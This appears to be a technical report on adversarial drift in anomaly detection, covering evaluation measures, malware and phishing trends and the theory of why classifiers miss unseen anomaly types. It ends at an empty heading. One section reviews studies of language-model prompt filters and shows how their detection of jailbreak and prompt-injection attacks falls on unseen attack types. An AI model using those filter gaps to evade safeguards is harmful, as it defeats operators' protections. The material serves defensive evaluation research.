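# Adversarial drift in anomaly detection: recognising kinds of anomaly that were absent from training

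## What an anomaly detector does and what adversarial drift means

Anomaly detection is the task of finding anomalies, which *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines as observations that deviate considerably from some concept of normality. Banks use it to spot fraudulent card payments, companies to spot intruders on their networks, and manufacturers to spot damaged parts. An engineer collects examples of what is normal, and anything that differs considerably from them counts as an anomaly, so two anomalies may have nothing in common.

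In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a camera-based detector to tell drones from everything else in the sky. They trained it on 328 pictures of drones and, as counter-examples, 110 of birds, 109 of bald eagles and 109 of airliners. They then tested it on kinds of object that were absent from the training data, including jeeps and construction cranes.

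Drones are the "normal" class here, even though the operator is looking for them, because "normal" means only the class the detector is meant to recognise. All other objects are anomalies, however ordinary they are. Birds, eagles and airliners are known anomalies, because the training data included labelled examples of them. Jeeps and cranes, which were absent from the training data, are unseen anomalies. Flagging an unseen anomaly is called zero-shot generalisation.

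Many detectors are trained on normal data alone. Researchers call this approach unsupervised or semi-supervised, and Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, call it zero-positive learning. Ruff and colleagues find "semi-supervised" confusing here and keep the word for training sets that include some labelled anomalies. In this report, a "normal-only detector" is one trained without labelled anomalies, and a "detector with labelled anomalies" is one trained with some, such as the drone detector.

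### Scores, thresholds and errors

An anomaly detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In their formal account, Ruff and colleagues derive the score from a density p(x), which is high where normal data are common and low where they are rare. The score is −log p(x), so rare inputs score high. The method assumes that normal data occupy a fairly small region, while anomalies may appear anywhere else. Estimating a full density takes a lot of data, so practical detectors often use a substitute. For example, Han and colleagues describe using the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. After training on normal data, the network should rebuild normal inputs well and other inputs badly.

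Suppose a test has 100 drone pictures and 300 crane pictures, and at some threshold the detector flags 240 of the cranes and 5 of the drones. Recall, the share of anomalies that it flags, is 240/300 = 0.80. The false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that it flags, is 5/100 = 0.05. A lower threshold might flag 285 cranes and 20 drones, for a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.20. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Missing a fraud or an illness does serious harm, but a system that monitors a large stream of data can produce more false alarms than its operators can handle.

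To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly use two measures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. *RAD* (2026), a paper on anomalies in relational data, interprets this area as the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative, where "positive" means the class the measure treats as its target. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

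The other measure, average precision, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of the selected inputs that belong to the target class. At the first threshold above, 240 of the detector's 245 alarms are for cranes, so its precision on anomalies is 0.98. Lau and colleagues make drones the target instead. At the same threshold, 155 pictures pass as drones, of which 95 are drones and 60 are cranes, so precision is 0.61. When drones are the target, recall is the share of drones that the detector accepts.

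### Why the same average precision can be chance or good

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any test, but its average precision depends on the proportion of pictures that are drones. In the earlier example of 100 drones and 300 cranes, a quarter of the pictures are drones. If a detector assigns scores at random, about a quarter of the pictures it accepts as drones will be drones, whatever the threshold, so its average precision is about 0.25. Pooling all the kinds of anomaly in Lau and colleagues' test set gives roughly 28 other pictures for every drone. Random guessing has an average precision of 0.035 on that mix, so a detector with an average precision of 0.25 does about seven times better than chance.

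McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give formulas that show where the difference comes from. Let t be the score of a randomly drawn positive, FPR(t) the share of negatives that score above t, and F(t) the share of all inputs that score above t. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

Average precision = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of FPR(t)/F(t)

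A random detector ranks negatives and positives alike, so FPR(t) equals F(t) and their ratio is 1. The expression then reduces to 1 minus the share of negatives, which is the share of positives. For the same detector, FPR(t) averages one half, so AUROC is 0.5 whatever the mix of classes.

The chance level can be high. If anomalies are the target in the crane test, guessing scores 0.75 on the same 400 pictures. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that even 0.90 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, can correspond to random predictions. But *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives a chance level of 0.09 when there is one positive for every ten negatives.

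Researchers disagree about which measure to use when the target class is rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, gives a simulated case in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32 on the same data. The ranking is good overall, but negatives are so numerous that even a small fraction of them outnumbers the positives near the top. *RAD* favours average precision for similar reasons, and adds that operators often inspect only the highest-ranked alerts. McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule that average precision is better for rare classes. They prove that correcting any misordered neighbouring pair raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises average precision more when the pair's scores are high. They argue that the choice should depend on which errors matter to the user rather than on how rare the class is.

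Their theorem implies that the effect of a missed unseen anomaly on average precision depends on which class is the target. If anomalies are the target, the missed anomaly sits low in the ranking, where moving it up raises average precision only a little. If drones are the target, a jeep mistaken for a drone sits near the top, where errors lower average precision most. AUROC varies more from run to run in imbalanced tests, and *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* reports that random predictions can reach about 0.75 in a single run by chance.

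### Two meanings of "adversarial drift"

Machine learning researchers use "concept drift" to mean changes in data that make a trained model outdated. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, applied the idea to malicious software, which constantly evolves to defeat detection. A year later, Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013) used the narrower term "adversarial drift" in the title of their paper, *Approaches to adversarial drift*. In lecture slides on that paper, also titled *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, Baqazi summarises the term as covering changes that someone designs to evade the classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier.

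Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, adopted the term "adversarial drift" for changes that meet three conditions. Only the malicious samples change. The change depends on the classifier in use, because the opponent probes it before trying to evade it. The change also lowers the classifier's performance.

Their toy example shows how the choice of classifier shapes the drift. A legitimate sample has two features with the values (1, 1), and a malicious one has (0, 0). If the defender's classifier checks only the first feature, the opponent learns to set that feature to 1 but cannot find out by probing whether the second one matters. Attacks may then arrive as (1, 0), which the defender can still distinguish from legitimate data by checking the second feature. If the classifier checks both features, the opponent learns to submit (1, 1), an exact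 copy of a legitimate sample, and retraining on the same features cannot separate the two. Kantchelian and colleagues called this outcome data nullification.

Lau and colleagues use "adversarial drift" much more broadly, for any movement of the test anomalies away from the anomalies in training. They cite two papers on evasion attacks for the term, but nothing in their drone test set is trying to evade detection. They vary both what a picture shows and which collection it comes from. Vultures and airships are close to the eagles and airliners of the training set. Aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10 are familiar subjects at lower resolution. Jeeps and cranes are unfamiliar subjects in familiar imagery, and trucks from CIFAR-10 differ from the training set in both subject and collection.

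The two usages classify some events differently. Lau and colleagues would count a jeep as drift even if the detector flags it correctly. Sethi and Kantardzic would not, because nobody designed the jeep to get past the classifier and performance did not suffer. This report uses the term in the wider sense, to mean a difference between the anomalies met in use and those in training, whatever its cause. Cases where an opponent causes the difference are identified as such.

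### Drift, normality shift and adversarial examples

Adversarial drift changes the anomalies, but the normal class can also change, which is called normality shift. Han and colleagues trace it to everyday causes such as software patches, new devices and changes in users' habits. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a case in the software behind a parking service. Before an update, processor use stayed between 0.22 and 0.52. Afterwards it often dropped to zero and at times came close to 1.0. The update was planned, but a detector fitted to the old pattern could well raise an alarm. Cao, Zhu and Pang note in *Anomaly Detection Under Distribution Shift* (2023) that new lighting, poses or backgrounds can cause normality shift in images. For the drone camera, a new model of drone would have the same effect.

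The typical result is a false alarm, because a normal input no longer matches the pattern learned in training. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs*. Han and colleagues also expect more missed anomalies. The damage can be large. *RankShift* (2026), a method that tracks the mix of event categories in a database, reached an AUROC of 0.923 on a system log when the data were split randomly, but 0.699 when the first half of the log was the reference and the second half was the test.

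Detectors trained only on normal data have no training anomalies to go out of date. Han and colleagues call them immune to drift in the anomalies, but more affected when normality shifts. They can still miss new kinds of anomaly, because one that closely resembles normal data will get a low score. They also cannot tell on their own whether an unfamiliar input is an anomaly or a new form of normal, so somebody has to label it. In live systems, normal and anomalous data may both change. *AnoShift* (2022) followed ten years of network traffic in which both did, and detectors performed worse the further the test data lay from the training period. A drop in performance does not by itself show which class changed.

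Adversarial examples are a separate weakness, in which someone alters an input slightly so that a trained model misjudges it. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* distinguishes these attacks on finished models from poisoning, which attacks the learning process. An attacker can target either drones or birds, though Lau and colleagues point out that each class can be attacked in only one direction, by making a drone look less like a drone or a bird look more like one.

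| Change | Class affected | Example for the drone camera | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial drift | Anomalies | Jeeps and cranes appear after training with birds, eagles and airliners | A jeep passes as a drone |
| Normality shift | Normal data | A new model of drone comes into use | The detector rejects a drone |
| Adversarial example | Either class, through individual inputs | Someone adds a faint pattern to a picture of a drone or a bird | The detector rejects the drone or accepts the bird |

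Drift and deliberate alteration can overlap. An opponent who submits altered malicious inputs in bulk changes the whole population of anomalies, and this is adversarial drift caused by an opponent. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a simulated attack of this kind, which probes a classifier, keeps the samples that pass, and generates further attacks from them. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, notes that most research has nevertheless treated drift and deliberate alteration separately.

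## Where new kinds of anomaly come from and why detectors must catch them unseen

Some new kinds of anomaly appear because criminals switch methods once defenders have learned to catch the old ones, but not every cause involves an opponent. Training sets also lack kinds of anomaly that nobody had noticed when the data were collected, and new equipment changes how a familiar anomaly looks. Some faults and illnesses are too new or too rare to appear in any collection.

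### Opponents give up methods that get caught

Phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain a password or other access, is a well-documented recent case. Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins, publishes yearly figures on how intruders first got in. Email phishing accounted for 22% of cases in 2022, according to SecurityWeek's news report *M-Trends 2026* (2026), but fell to 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Phishing by telephone rose to 11% in 2025 and became the second most common way in. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, links the change to better automated email controls, after which criminals turned to live conversation.

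These are shares of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated, so they exclude phishing emails that filters stopped. Criminals may be sending as many phishing emails as ever. The change still matters to defenders because email filters do not cover phone calls, and a detector cannot flag anomalies in a channel it does not monitor, however well it generalises.

SecurityWeek reports that Google identified 714 new families of malicious software (groups of closely related programs) in 2025, or about two a day, up from 632 in 2024. It also reports that in 2025 Google counted 90 exploited "zero-days", which are software flaws that attackers use before the maker has released a fix.

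But a new family is not always new to a detector. The security company Recorded Future (2026) counted 215 software flaws under active attack, but found that attackers reused established methods once they were inside. *Is It Overkill?*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, found something similar in Android apps from 2015 to 2021. The number of distinct app features, such as the web addresses and system functions an app uses, grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end of 2021. A detector trained only on those first three months got worse over the years. With monthly retraining, it performed about equally well whether it kept the original 20,000 features or used a newly chosen set each time.

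So the original measurements still held most of the information needed to recognise later malware. The old features had changed in frequency and combination, and the original detector was applying an outdated rule to them. This is encouraging for zero-shot generalisation, because a detector can only flag an unseen anomaly if the anomaly produces unusual measurements.

### Training sets hold only what somebody noticed

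A labelled collection covers the anomalies that were common and recognised when somebody compiled it. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) measured how much this limits a classifier's performance on later data, using Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained one classifier on the first six months of apps. For each later month, they trained a second classifier on the same apps plus half of that month's, then tested both on the other half. Where the second did much better, they checked which malware families accounted for the gap.

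Two malware families, Airpush and Dnotua, accounted for most of the decline. Detection improved markedly when the researchers added later examples of Dnotua to the training data. Adding only each month's new malware worked almost as well as adding the new harmless apps too, so changes in harmless apps contributed little to the decline. Because the analysis covered only the five largest families, it cannot show how much the many small ones contributed.

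The intrusions that get noticed are also a biased sample. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives intruders lasting access, averaged 393 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. A training set compiled at any time will therefore underrepresent the intrusions that are best at hiding.

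Some anomalies can never be labelled properly. Many organisations keep their system logs for only 90 days, so when they discover an intrusion that began a year ago, the logs showing how it began are gone.

### Changed conditions and rare events

The same anomaly can look different when the instrument or the setting changes. Lau and colleagues' drone test included a mild case, in which aeroplanes and birds appeared at a lower resolution than in training. Similarly, a new hospital scanner or new lamps above a factory's production line may change the images even when the illnesses or defects stay the same.

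Mandiant describes a more drastic case in company networks. Many servers are virtual machines, which run as software on a larger host computer. Some intruders now copy a server's entire disk from the host's storage system and extract the database of user accounts from the copy. Older attacks stole the same database, but this method causes no activity on the server itself, so the security software running there cannot detect it. The host often cannot run such software.

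Other anomalies are missing because they are new to everyone. Covid-19 was unknown before December 2019, so no collection of chest scans labelled earlier could include it as a category. Rarity has a similar effect, and simple arithmetic shows how large it is. Suppose a kind of anomaly makes up a share p of all anomalies, and a training set holds n anomalies drawn at random. The probability that the set contains no example of that kind is:

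(1 − p)ⁿ

The drone detector's training set had 328 anomalies. A kind that makes up one in a thousand anomalies has a 72% chance of being absent from a set that size. With 3,000 anomalies the chance falls to 5%, but if there are 100 such kinds, about five will still be missing. Malware also has many rare kinds. Chow and colleagues found 177 families in their data, most with few samples. The problem is acute in a well-run factory, because it produces few damaged parts to learn from.

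### Why operators cannot wait for examples

In network security, operators cannot rely on adding each new kind of anomaly to the training set, because labelled examples arrive too slowly and the first few cases can do serious harm. Mandiant estimates that attackers began exploiting new software flaws, on average, seven days before the maker released a fix. Once inside, the first group of intruders often passes its access to a second group, which may steal data or encrypt it for ransom. The median time between entry and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Even a label produced the same afternoon would come too late for the first victim, though it could protect other organisations.

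Labels often arrive later than that, as the figures on hidden intruders show. In 44% of ransomware cases, the attackers informed the victim.

An opponent can also deliberately exploit gaps in the training set. The opponent does not need to know what the set contains, because they can submit trial inputs and see which ones the detector accepts, as in the probing that Sethi and Kantardzic simulated. Adding the latest attack to the training set closes one gap, but the opponent can still look for another.

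For these reasons, Kutscher advises companies to use detectors that flag departures from normal behaviour, rather than rely solely on lists of known warning signs. These detectors raise false alarms, because they also flag new kinds of normal behaviour. Zero-shot generalisation is most useful where a single miss does a lot of damage and labels arrive slowly. Regular retraining may be enough where anomalies change gradually and someone labels them promptly.

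### Prompt filters tested on unseen attack types

Filters for language models face all of these pressures. A prompt filter checks the text sent to a model and blocks prompts that seem to request something harmful or to override the operator's instructions. Harmless prompts are the normal class, and harmful ones are the anomalies. New jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safety training, circulate publicly and change over time.

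In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how this change affected a filter that was not retrained. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023, and trained the filter on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later, a large relative increase, though it still caught 94.5%. The drift was slow enough that a filter retrained weekly on its own predictions could keep up with most of it.

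This was a fairly easy test. The researchers studied general-purpose jailbreaks written by people, many sampled by popularity on a public website, and assumed that attackers were not tailoring prompts to the filter. Popular jailbreaks tend to be variations on earlier ones. Tests that exclude a whole type of attack from training better show how a detector performs on unfamiliar attacks.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained and tested a filter on 5,441 artificial prompts in 16 categories. The filter was based on DeBERTa, a small language model often used for classification. Its accuracy was 100% when training and test prompts came from the same random mix, but fell to 75.5% when three types of attack appeared only in the test. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 66.0% on that second test, because 66.0% of its prompts were malicious.

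The random test was too easy because many of its prompts opened with the same words as training prompts, but repeated wording does not explain the whole difference. In the harder test, the wording was new for every type of attack, and the filter still caught all the attacks of types it had trained on. In a repeat of the experiment, every attack it missed belonged to a withheld type. Withheld types varied widely in difficulty: the filter caught 88.1% of one and only 18.2% of another. Neither more training prompts of the old types nor a larger model helped consistently.

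Akhi then added 24 examples of the two main withheld types to the training set. On a test limited to those types and harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Akhi also wrote harmless prompts in formats similar to those of the attacks. For one type, adding the examples reduced the share of these prompts that the filter correctly allowed from 92.0% to 9.3%. The filter had apparently learned to block the format, since the training set contained no harmless prompts that used it.

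Another way to test generalisation is to hold out a whole source of data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 collections totalling about 105,000 prompts. The filters in this study read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. A filter built on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but only 0.912 when Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it. Across four language models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

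Many of the held-out collections contained familiar kinds of attack written or gathered differently, so part of the fall comes from changed conditions rather than new kinds of attack. The results were also hard to predict from ordinary tests. The filter built on Llama and a filter built on a smaller model both scored above 0.99 on those tests, but on one held-out collection made up entirely of attacks, the Llama filter caught 98.9% and the other caught none.

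Published filters show a similar weakness. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The best on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. An IBM filter had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly. None of the nine filters with separate scores for the two sets classified more than 51.0% of the new prompts correctly.

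The new set was small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young acknowledges that it may be biased towards styles of attack expected to succeed. It also had a higher proportion of harmful prompts than the public set, which lowers the scores of filters that let most prompts through. This cannot explain the result for Qwen3Guard, which handled harmless prompts and public attacks about equally well. More seriously, the filters' makers may have trained on the public prompts. If they did, the 91.0% was inflated, and the fall is weaker evidence of how unusual the new prompts were.

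Detection rates do not always fall on unseen kinds of attack. *AdvGuard*, a filter described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), had a mean recall of 99.98% on attack families left out of its training, with no false alarms. All four families were meant to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so a held-out family may have had much in common with the other three. Zero-shot generalisation seems far easier within one narrow task than across the whole range of harmful prompts.

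A miss can also depend on where the operator sets the threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a filter on three attack families that differed from its training data. At the default threshold of 0.25, the filter caught every prompt from two families and none from the third. The missed prompts had an average score of 0.05, and the filter caught all 60 of them at a threshold of 0.03. The lower threshold is usable only if few harmless prompts score above it, and an operator cannot know in advance which threshold an unseen attack will require.

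### Are normal-only detectors immune?

All of these filters learned from labelled attacks. Han and colleagues argue that detectors trained only on normal data are immune to drift in the anomalies, because they have learned nothing about particular anomalies and so have nothing to unlearn when those change. They add that such a detector treats an anomaly as the opposite of normal, so if it keeps up with changes in normal data, it should in theory handle changes in the anomalies too.

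Their results on a supercomputer's system log support the first part of this. The log covers 214 days. They trained a detector called DeepLog on normal entries from the beginning and tested it at later dates without updating it. They report false alarms, missed anomalies and the F-score, which combines precision and recall:

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of anomalies caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of anomalies missed. Solving for TP gives the approximate precision and recall in the last two columns.

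| Test date | False alarms | Missed anomalies | F-score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,404 | 135 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Second | 903 | 34 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Third | 6,585 | 39 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

The detector kept catching nearly all the anomalies, but it became less useful because, by the third date, almost three in four of its alarms were false. New kinds of anomaly were not the cause, so collecting examples of them would not have addressed the problem.

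Chow and colleagues found the reverse in Android apps, where changes in the normal class had little effect on their classifier. The two results are compatible because each detector was most affected by changes in the kind of data it relied on. The classifier had learned from labelled malware, while DeepLog had learned only from normal entries.

"Immune" is still too strong a word. New anomalies do not make a normal-only detector's training out of date, but they can change how many anomalies it catches. Let R₁ be the detector's recall on one kind of anomaly and R₂ its recall on another, and let w₁ and w₂ be their shares of all anomalies. Then:

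Overall recall = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂

Suppose the detector catches 95% of the first kind of anomaly, which looks very unlike normal data, and 30% of the second, which looks much like it. If nine in ten anomalies are of the first kind, overall recall is 88.5%. If the split becomes even, recall drops to 62.5%, although the detector, its threshold and the normal data are unchanged. Little of this effect could be seen in the supercomputer log, because nobody there was adapting to the detector.

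The argument that anomalies are the opposite of normal assumes that the detector has learned exactly which inputs are normal, but Han and colleagues themselves note that what a model learns always deviates somewhat from the truth. An anomaly that falls within that deviation gets a low anomaly score. Even a perfect model of normal data could not distinguish an anomaly from a normal event that produces the same measurements.

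Intruders have good reason to make their activity look normal. Mandiant reports that some prefer genuine login details to custom-made malware, and use a system's built-in tools so that their activity blends in with that of its administrators. Some stay undetected for more than a year. When intruders switch from unusual software to stolen passwords, the anomalies become more like the normal data, and a detector trained only on normal data will miss more of them.

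## Why a classifier trained on known anomalies misses new ones

Any detector can miss an anomaly that resembles normal data, but a classifier trained on known anomalies can also accept an input that looks nothing like normal data, as long as it looks even less like the anomalies in the training set. This happens because even the best possible classifier judges an input by how well it fits one class relative to the other.

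### The ratio a classifier estimates

Let h₁(x) be the density of normal data at an input x, and h₂(x) the density of anomalies there. If a share s of all inputs is normal, then normal inputs near x occur in proportion to s·h₁(x), and anomalies in proportion to (1 − s)·h₂(x). A classifier makes the fewest errors by choosing the more common of the two, so it should accept x as normal when:

h₁(x) / h₂(x) ≥ (1 − s) / s

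An operator who cares more about one kind of error can replace the right-hand side with a different threshold, ρ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other rule with the same false positive rate has higher recall.

The guarantee holds only if h₂ is the density of the anomalies the detector will meet, and nobody knows that density in advance. A training set provides only samples of known anomalies, whose density is h₋. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* that training a plain classifier on these samples amounts to assuming that h₂ = h₋.

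The assumption is most harmful where normal data are rare but known anomalies are even rarer. There h₁ is small, but h₋ is so much smaller that the ratio h₁/h₋ is very large, and the classifier accepts the input. Lau, Zhou and colleagues call this the "false negative modeling" problem, where a false negative is an anomaly that the detector accepts.

A classifier might be trained with healthy patients as the normal class and sick patients with high blood pressure as the known anomalies. A new patient then arrives with very low blood pressure. Few healthy people have such a reading, but it is even rarer among people with high blood pressure, so the classifier judges the patient healthy. One remedy is to add evenly spread artificial anomalies to the training set. This keeps the density of anomalies, which is the denominator in the ratio the classifier uses, from approaching zero.

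### A one-dimensional example

Suppose normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and known anomalies follow N(4,1). The constants in front of the two densities are the same and cancel, which leaves:

h₁(x) / h₋(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4x)

With equal numbers of normal inputs and known anomalies, the threshold is 1, and the classifier accepts everything below x = 2. It works well on the data it was built for, flagging 97.7% of the known anomalies and only 2.3% of normal inputs.

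Normal data fall as low as x = −4 only about three times in 100,000, so a person looking at the normal data alone would find an input there very suspicious. But the ratio at that point is e^24, or about 2.6 × 10^10, so the classifier accepts the input with near certainty. It grows more confident as inputs move further from the normal data in this direction, and at x = −10 the ratio is e^48.

Changing the threshold does not help. To reject an input at −4, the operator would have to raise the threshold above e^24. The classifier would then accept only inputs below −4 and reject more than 99.99% of normal data.

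The classifier has divided the line at 2 and labels everything to the left as normal, however far away it is. *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Seck and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem. Anomalies often have no features in common, so a boundary that separates normal data from one kind of anomaly may not separate it from another.

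### When a plain classifier does catch new kinds

How badly the classifier fails depends on how widely the known anomalies are spread. Suppose they are still centred on 4 but have a standard deviation of 2. Their density then falls off more slowly than that of normal data in both directions, so the classifier accepts only inputs between about −4.3 and 1.7. It would flag 37% of unseen anomalies drawn from N(−4,1), compared with about one in a billion before, but its false positive rate would rise to about 5%.

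Plain classifiers can generalise much better on photographs than the one-dimensional example suggests. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained classifiers to tell photographs of one class of object from random other photographs, none of which showed the kinds of object used as anomalies in the test. The mean AUROC was 0.977 on 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 0.973 for a method designed to keep normal data close together. With only 64 random photographs as training anomalies, the plain classifier outperformed the best earlier methods.

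Variety among the training anomalies improved the results, but even photographs from a single class worked surprisingly well. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues suspect that each photograph contains informative detail at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. When they blurred the training anomalies, performance dropped quickly. The method that keeps normal data together did better than the classifier when the blurring was strong enough, and also on simple images of handwritten digits. The size of the risk from the false negative modeling problem therefore depends on the data. For example, a bank with examples of two kinds of fraud has no obvious equivalent of a random photograph to train on.

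### What a normal-only detector assumes about anomalies

A normal-only detector avoids the ratio and accepts x when normal data are common enough there:

h₁(x) ≥ ρ

This is the earlier rule with h₂(x) = 1 for every x, so it is the best rule if anomalies are spread evenly over all possible inputs. In the one-dimensional example, accepting inputs between −2.28 and 2.28 gives the same false positive rate as the classifier, 2.3%. The rule rejects the input at −4, but it flags 96% of the known anomalies, compared with the classifier's 98%.

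In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) proved that finding inputs where normal data has low density is equivalent to a classification task. They label the normal samples as one class and draw a second class from a reference distribution chosen by the engineer. If normal samples make up a share 1/(1 + ρ) of the total, the best classifier accepts exactly the inputs where the density of normal data relative to the reference exceeds ρ. They add that many popular methods, including nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use a uniform reference distribution.

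Whether a spread is "even" depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a bank expects fraudulent payments to be spread evenly between £1 and £10,000. Half of them would then exceed £5,000. If the bank records the logarithm of the amount instead and expects an even spread on that scale, half would exceed £100. The two choices can lead to different detectors for the same payments.

In *Novelty detection*, Scott and Blanchard (2009) argue that the density rule is optimal only if anomalies have a constant density, which they consider extremely unlikely. The rule can perform arbitrarily badly if the density of anomalies is far from constant and they overlap substantially with normal data.

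In *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, El-Yaniv and Nisenson defend the rule of rejecting the rarest inputs. They treat detection as a game in which an opponent chooses how anomalies are distributed, and the detector must keep its false positive rate below a limit. Among rules that always give the same answer for the same input, this one performs best in the worst case. To prove this, they assume that an opponent who can favour a common event over a rare one can also do the reverse.

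When that assumption fails, the density rule, which rejects the rarest events in normal data, may not catch the most anomalies. Suppose three events have probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85 in normal data, and the false positive limit is 0.10. The detector can then reject the first event or the second, but not both. If anomalies produce these events with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, rejecting the first catches 1% of anomalies and rejecting the second catches 2%. An engineer who knows something definite about future anomalies can therefore improve on the density rule, but without that knowledge the rule protects against the worst case.

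### Drift changes recall but not the false positive rate

Let A be the set of inputs that a detector accepts. Its two main measures of performance are then:

False positive rate = 1 − (share of normal data inside A)

Recall = 1 − (share of anomalies inside A)

Anomalies do not appear in the first line, so as long as the detector and the normal data stay the same, a change in the anomalies can affect recall but not the false positive rate. The table compares the two rules from the one-dimensional example, both with a false positive rate of 2.3%, as the centre of the anomalies moves.

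| Centre of the anomalies | Recall of the classifier | Recall of the normal-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the known kind) | 98% | 96% |
| 2 | 50% | 39% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| −2 | 0.003% | 39% |
| −4 | 0.0000001% | 96% |

The classifier outperforms the normal-only rule when anomalies stay on the side it was trained on but move closer to the normal data. On the other side it does worse than guessing, because it flags a smaller share of anomalies than of normal inputs. For anomalies centred on −4, its AUROC would be about 0.002. The normal-only rule performs equally well on both sides, but it too fails when anomalies reach the middle of the normal range.

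Operators may not notice when the classifier stops catching anomalies. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive each day and ten of them are anomalies. The classifier raises about 227 false alarms, plus ten correct ones while the anomalies are of the known kind. If the anomalies move to −4, the daily total drops from about 237 alarms to 227, but the number of false alarms typically varies by about 15 from day to day by chance. The shift in normal data in Han and colleagues' supercomputer log was easier to notice because it produced extra false alarms.

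### No detector catches every kind of anomaly

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that if anomalies sometimes fall where normal data can also occur, no test can separate the two without error.

They also prove that, outside special cases, when a detector reduces each input to a single score, some distribution of anomalies differs from the normal data but produces exactly the same distribution of scores. The detector then flags the same share of these anomalies as of normal inputs, which is no better than guessing.

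The one-dimensional example contains such a case. The density of N(0,1) is the same at x and −x, so the normal-only score does not depend on the sign. If a faulty sensor drops the minus sign from every reading, its output is clearly abnormal because negative values never occur. But the distribution of scores is unchanged, so at a false positive rate of 2.3%, recall is also 2.3%. An engineer looking at a hundred readings together would notice the fault, but a detector that judges one reading at a time cannot. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof to show that a single score can also fail to distinguish different kinds of anomaly, and uses several measurements of each input instead.

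An opponent who knows the rule can exploit these gaps. In El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game, an opponent with no restrictions sends only inputs that the detector accepts, and recall falls to zero. The detector can keep recall above zero only by flagging inputs at random. If it flags 5% of all inputs, it catches 5% of the anomalies. El-Yaniv and Nisenson conclude that the problem is worth studying only with limits on the opponent, and calculate the best strategy for one such limit, a minimum statistical distance between the anomalies and the normal data.

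These proofs do not show that overlap causes every failure in practice. Image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to their own training images. Some researchers suggested that house numbers lie in a tiny, dense part of the true CIFAR-10 distribution. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with unlimited samples. They attribute the high densities to estimation errors, which better models could reduce.

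### When detection is learnable

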